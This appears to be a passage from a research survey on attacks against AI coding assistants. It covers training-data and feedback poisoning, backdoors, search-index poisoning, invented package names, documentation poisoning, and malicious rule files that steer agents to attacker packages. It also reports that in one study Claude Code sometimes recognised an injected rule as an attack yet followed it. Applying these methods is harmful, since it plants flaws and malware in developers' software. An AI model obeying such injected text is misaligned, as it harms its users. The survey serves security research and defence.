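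Tran and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can put a trigger into the developer's prompt. Schuster's attack doesn't assume this, because the developer supplies both the trigger and any copyright notice that identifies the target. The formatter adds regularity by applying the same style to a whole file, whatever the file is about, without the developer thinking about it.

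A backdoor tied to a popular style gives the attacker less control over who is affected. It reaches everyone who uses that style, so it is poorly suited to targeting one company. The attacker also still has to persuade people to install the model. Researchers ran a user study with a poisoned assistant to examine what people do with its suggestions.

### Poisoning through user feedback

Many coding assistants record whether users accept, reject or correct their suggestions, and operators use this feedback to improve the system. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *FDI* that an attacker can open an account and supply false feedback. For example, the attacker might ask for a function that connects to a website, receive a safe answer, and "correct" it to a version that doesn't check the site's identity. If the operator trains on such corrections, other users may later receive the insecure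 version.

This lets the attacker choose which assistant to attack, instead of publishing poisoned repositories and waiting for someone to collect them. The attacker can also test the assistant after its next update and try again if the attack failed. Some systems discard feedback that contains syntax errors or changes too much of the suggestion, but an attacker can learn which rules apply through repeated tests.

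Sun and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two systems. The first was their own reconstruction of Jigsaw, a research system that stores users' corrections and shows similar ones to a language model as examples. They planted corrections containing instructions for the model, which then suggested dangerous operations and malicious links to other users. The second was an open-source code completer that they extended to keep training on feedback. A small number of false samples gave it a backdoor that made it suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious libraries.

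The researchers ran both experiments on systems they had built themselves. GitHub Copilot and Cursor also collect feedback from users who agree to share it, but the experiments don't show whether poisoned feedback would get through a large company's filters, or whether a few poisoned samples would have much effect among those from many honest users.

The paper's rule for checking an attack is also too simple: if *N* test queries produce no malicious output, the success rate is below 1/*N*. An attack that works 1% of the time would produce no malicious output in 100 queries about 37% of the time. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 queries without a malicious output. The same arithmetic applies to an operator who tests a model for a suspected backdoor.

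### Changing what the completer reads

The attack on Jigsaw changed the examples in the prompt, not the language model, so it is more like an adversarial example than like poisoned training data.

An attacker can get a similar result from an ordinary completer by changing the text just before the point of completion, for instance by adding a comment that makes an insecure option seem natural. Some completers also add fragments of other recently opened files to the prompt. If one of those files came from an attacker and uses an outdated protocol, the completer may suggest the same protocol.

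Even clean models are open to this influence. Schuster and colleagues noticed that once a developer had chosen an encryption mode, GPT-2 generally suggested the same mode later in the file. This is useful when the developer has chosen well, but it also spreads a bad choice.

Damage from malicious text in a prompt is easier to contain than damage from a poisoned model. It affects only developers whose prompts include the attacker's text, and it stops when someone removes that text. The attacker also has to get the text into the developer's files or another source the tool reads, such as a search index that supplies code to the model, whereas poisoned training data can affect people whose projects the attacker has never seen.

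### A percentage or a fixed number?

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset is safer, as the usual practice of reporting poisoning as a share of the data suggests. They kept the same 160 poisoned files and doubled the fine-tuning data to 160,000 files, which cut the poisoning rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. The success rate within ten suggestions fell much less, from 41.88% to 36.25% for Schuster's method and from 20.42% to 20.0% for TrojanPuzzle. Tripling the original data for one vulnerability again made no significant difference.

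In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a much larger test in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase.

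A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The team measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attacker had needed the same share at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. An attacker who can publish 250 documents but not 5,400 therefore still has reason to target larger models.

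One likely reason is that clean documents without the trigger phrase do little to correct the backdoor, however many there are, just as clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoored encoder unchanged. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would help offset the extra clean data.

Insecure code can be different, because when the trigger is simply the choice of an encryption mode, a larger collection usually contains more clean files that use a safe one. In the counting formula, 100 poisoned files against 100 clean files that all use CBC give ECB a probability of 50%, but doubling the clean files lowers it to 33%. A backdoor that also requires a rare feature, such as one project's copyright notice, would have far fewer clean counterexamples. A fixed number of poisoned files is therefore more likely to be enough for a targeted attack than for one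 aimed at everybody.

The planted behaviour was also very simple. Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors." A model can produce gibberish whatever text precedes the trigger, but to insert a useful vulnerability it has to find a suitable place and write working code with a particular flaw. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data.

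They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Answering harmful requests is more complicated than producing gibberish, but the model may already have known how to do it and needed only to learn when. The same could be true of common insecure code, which models already write without any attack.

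It is also uncertain whether a backdoor planted during the first stage of training would last. Companies train a model further to make it helpful and safe before they release it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survived that training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text.

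The closest evidence on vulnerable code is still the TrojanPuzzle experiment, which poisoned fine-tuning data and so did not test the effect of later training. Its comparison of dataset sizes also used a model with only 350 million parameters and increased the clean data by a factor of two or three, compared with more than 20 in the gibberish experiment. To test whether 250 documents could make a large model write vulnerable code, researchers would have to plant such code in the pretraining data, carry out the usual later stages of training, and test the finished model's completions.

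## Planting code in the search index

An attacker can leave the model unchanged and add code to the collection it searches. Suppose a company's coding assistant looks up examples in an index of public code before it writes a function. If the attacker publishes a vulnerable function and the index's operator adds it, the assistant may retrieve it when a developer asks for that kind of code.

A backdoor in code search works only after an operator has trained a model on poisoned functions, usually thousands of them. An item planted in the index can take effect at the next index update, and one may be enough, but the attack ends once the operator deletes it. The attacker must get the item into the index and guess roughly what developers will search for. The hard part is making it outrank legitimate results under the model's existing ranking, without a learned trigger.

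The danger from a planted function depends more on how many legitimate functions match the query than on the poisoning rate, because the planted function has to outrank them. If it ranks first, it does the same harm in an index of ten thousand functions as in one of ten million.

### Renaming a function to match a query

*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker can improve a function's rank just by renaming it and its variables. In one example, the query was "fastest way to load data" and the function wrote a table to a file. The attack renamed the function `load_fast` and gave its variables names such as `data` and `to_data`. The function's behavior didn't change, but its vector moved much closer to the query's.

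The attacker usually can't see inside the operator's search model, so the team worked out the new names on a surrogate, a freely available model that stands in for the real one. For each token *t* in a name and each possible replacement *t′*, the team estimated how much the swap would raise the similarity between function and query:

$$\text{influence}(t, t') = (e_{t'} - e_t)^\top g$$

Here *e* is the surrogate's vector for a token, and *g* is the gradient of the similarity, summed over the token's occurrences in that name. The team then added to the influence 0.1 times the replacement's closeness to the nearest query word. Suppose `blorp` has an influence of 0.50 and a closeness of 0.2, while `load` has 0.45 and 1.0. Their scores are 0.52 and 0.55, so the attacker uses `load`.

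The bonus helps because a nonsense word that works on the surrogate may have little effect on another model. Removing the bonus cut the average rise in similarity by about a fifth on the surrogate, but by more than two-fifths on a model the attack had not used.

The attack replaces every occurrence of a name with the same new name, keeps different names different, and preserves naming styles such as `snake_case`. It also preserves the structure of the syntax tree, the diagram of how a program's parts fit together. The renamed function may still fail in its old project, where other files may call it by its former name, but that hardly matters to an attacker who publishes a separate copy. Altering 10,000 snippets took about eight hours on one graphics card, or about three seconds each.

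### Does the attack work on other models?

Wang and colleagues designed their edits using CodeT5+, a small model with 110 million parameters. They then tested the edited snippets on OASIS (1.5 billion parameters), Nomic-embed-code (7 billion) and Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose weights are not public. The snippets came from CosQA, a dataset of Python code with web queries, and CLARC, a dataset of C++ code.

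The table compares two numbers for each model, on a similarity scale where identical vectors score 100. The gap is how much more similar a query is, on average, to its correct snippet than to an unrelated one. The rise is the average increase in a snippet's similarity to its target query after the attack.

| Search model | Gap, CosQA | Rise, CosQA | Gap, CLARC | Rise, CLARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
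| CodeT5+ (the surrogate) | 33.6 | 38.9 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| OASIS | 21.4 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 39.8 | 39.3 | 48.3 | 24.7 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 33.9 | 14.0 |

On the Python code, the attack closed at least four-fifths of the gap on every model, which made many unrelated snippets look about as relevant as the right answer. On the C++ code, it closed only 41% to 51% of the gap on the three models it wasn't designed for.

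This transfer is better than research on ordinary text search would suggest. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks designed on a surrogate model weaken when the surrogate differs from the real model, and they cite an earlier text attack that transferred poorly. Their own attack trains a language model on the rank changes it causes in the target system, which requires many queries to that system.

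Wang and colleagues don't know why their attack transfers so well, but suggest that the models may have learned from some of the same data. The three target models also use almost the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Success on all three may therefore be weaker evidence of transfer than success on three unrelated models would be.

The attacker doesn't need the developer's exact words. Rewording the CosQA queries so that about 41% of the tokens were new only reduced the average rise on Voyage-code-3 from 27.1 to 25.2.

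### From similarity to rank

The largest drops came from a test that strongly favored the attacker. For each CosQA query, the team altered about 50 snippets, a tenth of the unrelated ones in a collection of 500, and aimed them all at that query. Before the attack, Voyage-code-3 ranked the correct answer first for 79.4% of queries. The attack cut that share to 4.4%, or to 20.6% with only five altered snippets per query. On the C++ code, altering a tenth of the snippets reduced the share from 81.0% to 48.5%.

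In a more realistic test, 20 queries shared one collection, which contained one altered snippet from the attacker for each query. The mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.79 to 0.41 on CodeT5+, the surrogate model, from 0.79 to 0.67 on OASIS, and from 0.81 to 0.67 on Nomic-embed-code. When a correct answer slips from first place to second, its reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.5. If all of the loss came from such slips, the attacker's snippet took first place for about 15 of the 20 queries on CodeT5+, but only five or six on each of the other two models.

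Even those results may overstate how well the attack would work in practice. For each query, the team altered 50 different snippets and kept the one closest to the query according to CodeT5+. An attacker who wants to promote one particular vulnerable function can't choose among snippets this way. The collection was also tiny, and the altered snippet had to outrank only one correct answer per query, while a public index may hold hundreds of functions that do roughly the same thing.

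The snippets in these tests were also unrelated to the queries. As with backdoors, a sensible attacker would start with a function that already does what the user is searching for, which would need a smaller boost in the ranking.

### When a language model reads the results

In retrieval-augmented code generation, the developer may never see the search results. A language model reads the first few and writes new code, so a planted function has to meet two conditions. The retriever must include it among the results the model reads, and the model must then reproduce its flaw. The overall success rate is

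$$P(\text{retrieved and copied}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{copied} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose developers send 100 queries of the kind the attacker expects. The retriever returns the planted function for 40 of them, and the model copies the flaw in 30 of those 40 cases. The overall success rate is 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. The 75% has to be measured on only the 40 queries for which the retriever returned the planted function. If we used 30 out of 100 instead, we would count the retrieval failures twice and get 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%.

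An edit that helps meet one condition can make the other harder to meet. If the attacker fills the function with likely query words, the retriever might return it for 60 of 100 queries. But if the resulting strange names led the model to copy the flaw in only 45% of those cases, overall success would fall to 27%.

Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked language models to pick the function that matched a description from a list of candidates. With two altered functions on the list, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on Python fell from 96% to 81%. When the team dropped the rule about naming styles, the names became less coherent and accuracy fell only to 93%, even though these names raised similarity in a search model slightly more. The full attack lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro by 14 to 22 percentage points across five programming languages. The models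 only chose a function, so the test doesn't show whether they would have copied a flaw from it.

### Planting vulnerable code that already exists

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whole systems, from the query to the finished code. They used ReposVul, a collection of real functions in both vulnerable and repaired versions. They built the index from the repaired versions, and the attacker added vulnerable ones.

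When the attacker knew the query and added the most similar vulnerable function to the index, about 48% of the code that Code Llama wrote was vulnerable. An attacker who didn't know the queries had to add vulnerable code for many common tasks. When this code equaled 20% of the index, about 36% of the output was vulnerable. Both rates include any vulnerable code that the model would have written without an attack.

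Lin and colleagues also found that, with one of the two retrievers, the models they tested produced 6.5% more vulnerabilities when given three examples instead of one. Operators add examples because they make the generated code work better, but each one is another chance for a planted function to reach the model.

An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable code is limited to what is available. A flawed function for unpacking archives may be useless against a developer who wants to download a log file, even if the same kind of mistake can occur in both tasks.

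### CodePoisonRAG

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, removed this limitation by creating custom vulnerable functions. The attacker starts with a safe function for a task that developers are likely to request and changes the part that makes it safe. For instance, a function that lets users download log files might check that the requested name doesn't lead outside the log folder. The attacker replaces this check with a harmless-looking step that only trims spaces, then falsely states in a comment that the function validates all paths.

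The team made 85 such functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, and added them to an index of 12,053 repaired functions from ReposVul. The planted functions covered ten classes of weakness, including database and command injection, unsafe file paths and buffer overflows. The attacker planted one function for each expected task and had no access to the victim's system. A fast encoder found candidates, a second model reordered them, and the language model read the top three. Another language model, GLM-5.1, then judged whether the generated code contained the intended weakness.

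All 85 planted functions appeared in the top three results for their own queries, so the overall success rate equaled the copying rate. With Code Llama as the generator, both were 79/85, or 93%.

Each query described the task that its planted function performed, which helps explain the perfect retrieval. Rewording the queries made no difference. But when the team tried 50 other programming tasks that involved the same weaknesses, the retriever returned a planted function for only eight of them. Code Llama's output contained the weakness in six of those eight cases, so the attack succeeded on 12% of the 50 tasks. Eight cases are too few to measure the copying rate well, but the drop in retrieval from 100% to 16% shows how much the attack depends on the attacker guessing the task.

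The size of the index probably matters too. Husain and colleagues' index of about 6 million functions is nearly 500 times larger than this one. If it held 500 times as many good matches for each task, a single planted function would be much less likely to reach the first three results.

When the team replaced the planted functions with safe counterparts, Code Llama still wrote the weakness for 25 of the 85 queries. The attack therefore seems to account for about 54 of the 79 successes, an increase of 64 percentage points in the share of queries that produced the weakness.

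That baseline is only approximate. The team used a similarity score from 0 to 1 to compare code written by another model, Qwen 3.5, with both versions of each function. The average was 0.594 for the planted version and 0.169 for the safe original. If the two versions differed only by a missing check, these scores should have been close. Many of the planted functions must have differed from their originals in other ways, which may account for some of the effect.

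The false comments added little to the attack on Code Llama, which succeeded 79 times with them and 77 times without.

### The test against CodeGuarder

CodeGuarder is a defence that looks up security advice relevant to the request and adds it to the language model's prompt. Gadey and colleagues ran their attack with and without it on three generators:

| Generator | Successes without CodeGuarder | Successes with CodeGuarder |
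|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

CodeGuarder works almost entirely on the second condition. In the Code Llama test, 84 of the 85 planted functions still reached the model, so it received both the advice and the planted example. Qwen followed the advice more often than the other two models, but how often depended on the weakness. Successful attacks on Qwen fell from seven to two out of ten for unsafe file paths, but only from ten to nine for code injection. The defence also raised the average time per answer from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

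It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 40% to 71% comes from the attack, because the team reported no test of CodeGuarder on an index without planted functions and measured the clean baseline only for Code Llama. Qwen's 40% is not far above the 29% that Code Llama reached with safe examples and no defence, though the two models may have different baselines.

The results also depend on the judge. When the team replaced GLM-5.1 with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as the judge of Qwen's output, the attack's success rate rose from 80% to 100% without CodeGuarder and from 40% to 61% with it. Under both judges, the defence helped but left many weaknesses in place, though the exact percentages are uncertain. All three generators are also small models that run on a laptop, so the test doesn't measure how often a leading model of late 2026 would copy the same flaws.

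### Search manipulation in package registries

Criminals already publish large amounts of material on programmers' sites to influence search results. In *Exposing the Hidden Layer* (2025), Wu, Hong and colleagues examined 17,087,643 packages on npm, NuGet and Docker Hub, three registries where programmers publish software for others to install. They classified 3,801,682 of the packages, or 22%, as search spam.

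Web search engines tend to rank these registries highly. If a spammer publishes a package whose description promotes a casino or a free e-book, its page may appear near the top in searches for those words. The page links to a scam or to malicious software. An automatic classifier produced the count, but it seems reliable, since a manual check of 4,500 packages found only six wrongly labeled as spam.

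The scale of the spam shows that publishing in bulk is easy. One group activated 62,190 NuGet accounts in five days, and another published 390,390 npm packages in about a month. The spammers also varied the wording of package names, partly to match more searches. An attacker who planted code for many expected queries would need the same skills.

Registries responded at very different speeds. Wu and colleagues found that npm had cut the time an abusive package stayed online from as long as 73 months to about 2.5 hours. On Docker Hub, every abusive package they identified was still online when they reported it, after an average of more than two and a half years. Removing a package quickly helps only if no one has copied it yet. The researchers note that mirrors, which are copies of a registry, may keep a package after the registry deletes it. An operator's search index could also keep it.

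However, this spam is not evidence of attacks on neural code search. It targets general web search engines and exploits the reputation of the registries' websites. When labelling examples, the researchers looked for packages that sent people to outside sites and contained no executable code. Such packages have no functions for a code encoder to index and no flawed code for a language model to copy. The study shows that people will manipulate rankings through programmers' sites for profit, but not that anyone has yet done so to get vulnerable code into other people's programs.

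## Steering which library a coding assistant chooses

A coding assistant recommends a library whenever it writes an import statement. If a developer asks for a chart and the assistant's code begins with `import matplotlib`, the developer may never consider another library. An agent that can run commands may also install Matplotlib without asking.

Registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) distribute libraries as packages. Installing a package can run its publisher's code, and importing it runs more. A hostile package could imitate matplotlib and copy the developer's passwords while passing every call to the real library. A program that used the package would still draw the right chart, and a reviewer who read only the program would find no flaw in it.

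A suggested library can be a bad choice in four different ways:

| Case | The package when the assistant suggests it | What goes wrong | Does it take an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package | Exists, with hostile code inside | The code runs on installation or use | Yes |
| Invented name | Does not exist | Installation fails, until an attacker registers the name | Only to turn the error into an attack |
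| Vulnerable version | Genuine, but an unsafe release | The program inherits a known flaw | Only to exploit the flaw |
| Commercial favouring | Genuine and working | The choice serves a seller, not the developer | No, but somebody profits |

An invented package name becomes a malicious package once an attacker registers it, and a sound release becomes a vulnerable version when someone discovers a flaw in it.

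### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes generate code that imports nonexistent packages, because they predict plausible names without looking them up. An attacker can register such a name and infect the machines of developers who later install the package, but only if the model suggests the same name again.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) is the main early measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. It analysed 576,000 code samples from 16 models. The average rate was at least 5.2% of named packages for commercial models, compared with 21.7% for open models.

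*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reused that study's prompts on five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The share of answers with an invented package ranged from zero to 32.37%, the highest rate coming from Phi-4-mini, a small general-purpose model, on prompts about recently popular packages. The two largest models, both specialized in code, never exceeded 4%. The earlier study counted packages rather than answers, so comparing the results doesn't show whether the problem has become smaller. The new results also provide little evidence about the leading commercial assistants of late 2026.

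A library name that looks invented may be real. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models 112 Python questions and collected 87 different library names from the answers. They couldn't match four of the names to a known library, mostly because a Python package's registry name can differ from the name used to import it. For example, programs import the `pillow` package as `PIL`.

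A tool that checks only whether each package exists can make the opposite mistake. All six models used `myapp` as a placeholder for the developer's own program, but PyPI has a test package with that name, so such a tool would have approved it.

### Genuine libraries in vulnerable versions

An assistant can also choose the right library but an unsafe version of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, studied this in models that had not been attacked. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve 1,000 programming problems from Stack Overflow, then checked the library versions the models chose against a database of known vulnerabilities.

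When instructed to write a version number in a comment beside each import, the models gave at least one vulnerable version in 36.70% to 55.70% of the tasks, depending on the model. The range was 21.80% to 44.30% when they were instead asked for a requirements file, which lists the packages to install and may leave out their versions.

The results for comments are better evidence of which versions the models choose. When a model gave no version, the team assumed the newest release as of February 2026. In the requirements test, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6.45% of its 2,728 library uses, or about 176, but the study counted 427 uses with vulnerable versions. At least 251 of those versions therefore came from the team's assumption rather than the model. With comments, GPT-5.4 gave a version 95.18% of the time, and 46.20% of its tasks included a vulnerable version.

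In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's knowledge cutoff. The models still tended to choose older, popular releases, and often the same ones. For the numerical library numpy, 43% of the versions they gave were 1.24.3. If many programs use the same release, a flaw in it affects all of them, which makes the flaw more valuable to an attacker.

The rates probably overstate the danger to an average project. The study included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the vulnerable part. When Wang and colleagues tried to install the versions from the comments and check the code against them, only 19.70% to 63.20% of the tasks passed, depending on the model. Most failures happened during installation, so those versions could not have exposed a project to their vulnerabilities.

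### The same few libraries

Assistants also tend to choose the same libraries. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) gave two models a comment about importing a machine learning package, followed by the word `import`, and had each model finish the line 100 times. DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o chose it 98 times.

Those 100 trials are weak evidence of consistency because the team had turned off nearly all randomness, so repeated answers were to be expected. But increasing the randomness added little variety. Latendresse and colleagues, who tested a wider range of questions, also found that models tended to import established libraries. The libraries that their six models imported had a median age of almost eight years and a median of 6,962 GitHub stars.

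Coding assistants, like older library recommenders, favor popular libraries. This makes them less likely to suggest a new malicious package, so the attacker has to find a way to steer the assistant toward it.

A company that wants coding assistants to recommend its service could use the same methods as an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention that models may favour particular providers, but they did not measure this. A model's preference for popular libraries doesn't show that anybody paid for it, since the model would learn the same preference from ordinary public code. Commercial steering would be harder to detect than an attack, because a scanner would find nothing wrong with the package.

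### Manuals that recommend the attacker's package

Ye and colleagues built ImportSnare, an attack on assistants that look up documentation before they write code. The attacker alters manuals or code examples to recommend a particular package, publishes them where the assistant's search index will collect them, and uploads a malicious package under that name. The attacker can upload the package after publishing the documents, and so could first find out which names the assistant accepts.

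Each altered document contains two additions. One makes the document easier to retrieve. The attacker doesn't know what developers will ask, so the attack uses a set of realistic substitute questions and inserts a short string, often meaningless, at the end of a line. If *D* is the document, *E* the encoder, and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ the substitute questions that already retrieve the document, the attack looks for the string Δ that gives the highest average similarity:

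$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\left(E(D \oplus \Delta), E(q_i)\right)$$

Here, *D* ⊕ Δ is the document with the string inserted. Suppose the document's similarities to three questions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.5. A string that changes them to 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 raises the average to 0.6 and is worth keeping, even though the third similarity stays the same.

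The other addition is a comment that presents the attacker's package as a better choice than the original. Several language models wrote candidate comments, which the team translated into other languages. The attack keeps the comment that makes a small local model most likely to write the package's name. The name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36.

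The team tested 12 fake package names for Python, five for Rust and four for JavaScript. An attack succeeded if the generated code imported the fake package. The following averages give each name equal weight:

| Model | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 39% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 24% | 10% |
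| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 68% | 12% |

These averages are much lower than the abstract suggests. It reports success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as the charting libraries matplotlib and seaborn. For matplotlib, the rate passed 50% only on GPT-4o-mini, where it was 67.7%. It was 9.7% on GPT-4o and 3.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. For seaborn, only one of five fake names passed 50%, and only on two of the six models. The seaborn percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from just 15 questions.

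That name contained the word "malware", which shows that the models gave little weight to what a name implied. They were better at spotting misspellings. A misspelt version of `requests`, a library for contacting websites, fooled only GPT-4o-mini, 12.5% of the time.

For matplotlib, about seven of the ten documents each model received were poisoned, so the difference between 67.7% and 3.2% came from how the models responded to similar evidence. For JavaScript, only two or three of the ten were poisoned, which may be one reason for the low rates.

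In these tests, the attacker also tuned the documents on the same retrieval model that the victim used. With GPT-4o-mini and the fake version of scikit-learn, the attack succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate fell to 12.9% with one other retrieval model and to zero with two more. An attacker who guesses the wrong retrieval model may therefore achieve very little. Ye and colleagues also got the coding assistant Copilot to suggest a malicious package in a demonstration, but they did not measure how often the attack worked.

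### Skills and rule files

An attacker's text doesn't need to appear in search results if the assistant reads it every time. Many coding agents start each session by loading a rule file, which contains instructions about a project's style, tools and preferred libraries. A skill is a similar set of instructions for a type of task. Good rule files and skills take effort to write, so developers often download ones that others have shared.

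These files are meant to influence which libraries the agent uses, so an agent that follows a malicious recommendation in one is using the file as intended.

Liu and colleagues tested malicious skills on the same five open models. They compared a plain recommendation of the attacker's package with wording that another language model had improved over several rounds of trial and error. The table shows the results on prompts about long-established packages:

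| Model | Invented a package without an attack | Used the attacker's package after a plain recommendation | Used it after improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.76% | 7.14% | 78.57% |
| Phi-4-mini | 13.78% | 11.69% | 35.06% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3.64% | 66.67% | 89.66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0% | 61.29% | 93.55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0% | 87.50% | 100% |

The models that suggested the fewest nonexistent packages were the easiest to steer. They may be better at following instructions, whether benign or malicious. A low rate of invented package names therefore doesn't show that a model will resist this attack.

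The improved wording succeeded between 21.43% and 100% of the time across the four sets of prompts. The team ran these tests without the part of its method that rewards inconspicuous wording. In a separate test, the attack never worked when the skill omitted the package's name or disguised it heavily. The attacker therefore has to include a recognizable name, which a careful reader could look up.

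The study recorded only whether a model named the package, and it tested no commercial agents. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested commercial agents and counted how often they imported a package and how often its code ran. The team created harmless stand-ins for malicious packages and put them on a private copy of PyPI. Each one worked like the library it imitated but also printed a message so the team could tell when its code ran.

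The PackHallu attack uses a language model to work out why a malicious passage failed and to rewrite it, then tests the new versions on a practice agent. An agent may consider the attacker's package and then decide against it. PackHallu therefore searches for the package's name in the agent's intermediate output as well as in the final code, so the attacker can identify which failed versions came close.

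In the main test, five models ran in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agents imported the attacker's package in 79.29% of the tasks on average, and the package's code ran in 67.68%. These figures cover only tasks where the agent would normally have used the genuine library. The test also favoured the attacker, who had practised on the same agent and model.

PackHallu's attack also worked on agents that had not been used to develop it, but its success rate varied widely. Depending on the library, Cursor imported the attacker's package in 69% to 98% of tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 31% to 59%. With GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the rate was 97.92% for the data library pandas but 38.55% for numpy. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to replace very popular libraries because their training data contains so many examples of correct use.

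Most of these tasks asked for a short program from scratch. When agents had to change several files in an existing project, the rate fell to 18.60% (eight of 43 tasks). The surrounding code made the malicious passage a smaller part of the model's input, and probably also showed which library the project already used. Changing an existing project is closer to everyday work at a company, so the average of 79% is a poor estimate of the risk there.

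The records show that the attack succeeded in 27 of Claude Code's 87 numpy tasks. In 22 of those 27, the agent cited the rule as its reason, and in three others it recognized the text as an attack but followed it anyway. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and used numpy without comment in 11.

In the remaining 33 tasks, Claude Code tried to import the attacker's package, found that it wasn't installed, and went back to numpy. It therefore chose the attacker's package in 60 of the 87 tasks (69%), although the attack's success rate was only 31%. Many of those 33 attempts might have succeeded if the package had already been installed.

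The team had also turned off the agent's permission prompts. A developer who had to approve each installation might have noticed an unfamiliar name.

### Packages that coding agents have installed

Attackers have already published malicious packages that coding agents then used. In 2026, the security company ReversingLabs described a campaign it calls PromptMink, which included 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months. Most were on npm and targeted cryptocurrency developers.

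The campaign used two layers of packages. A bait package offered useful functions and contained no hostile code, but npm would also install its dependency, a second package that stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed one of these hostile packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and pointed the bait to it, so they could keep using the bait and whatever reputation it had gained.

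ReversingLabs found two cases in which agents had used the bait package `@solana-launchpad/sdk`. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, wrote that the package had a function the bot needed to create a cryptocurrency. On 28 February, a commit added the package to an automated trading program and listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

The commit shows that Claude Opus took part in the change, but not whether the model or a person picked the package. The bot's message is better evidence that an agent made the choice, though it is only the bot's own account.

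It is less certain that the attackers were targeting coding agents. ReversingLabs infers this partly from the packages' long descriptions of how well they worked, but such descriptions could also persuade people or raise a package's position in web searches. The company also says the campaign fooled agents more successfully than humans. Two examples can't establish this, especially since co-author labels and public posts may make agents' choices easier to trace than people's.

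Some of the hostile code contained leftover remarks from a language model, including a question about whether to make the package's documentation harder to read. This is good evidence that the attackers used AI to write their software, but not that they wrote it for AI to find. ReversingLabs also inferred, from similarities to earlier campaigns, that the attackers were Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The company sells tools for detecting malicious packages, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

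According to ReversingLabs, JFrog, another security company, reported on some of the packages in November 2025, and npm removed several of them. The report and the removals support the claim that the packages were malicious. But JFrog's report came before the two agent cases, so it can't confirm either.

Wang and colleagues' study of library versions cites an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations made to developers with the help of language models, which found that some of the recommended packages were malware. This suggests that the problem extends beyond one campaign, but it doesn't show whether anyone deliberately steered the models.

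When Ye and colleagues published ImportSnare in 2025, they knew of no real attack of the kind they had simulated. PromptMink comes close, but nobody has shown that the bait's documentation changed what the agents chose. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents the same tasks with the original documentation and with a plain description, then comparing how often they pick the package.

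## How these attacks differ from attacks on image and text classifiers

Adversarial examples and data poisoning are best known from research on classifiers, which give an input a label such as "cat", "stop sign" or "spam". Someone who thinks that code tools face a different kind of risk could point to five features of the attacks described so far:

1. The attacker wants a high place in a list or a plausible suggestion, not a wrong label.
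2. The attacker's edits have to leave a working program.
3. Outsiders can add to the data the tools learn from.
4. The attacker writes the item, and the victim writes the query.
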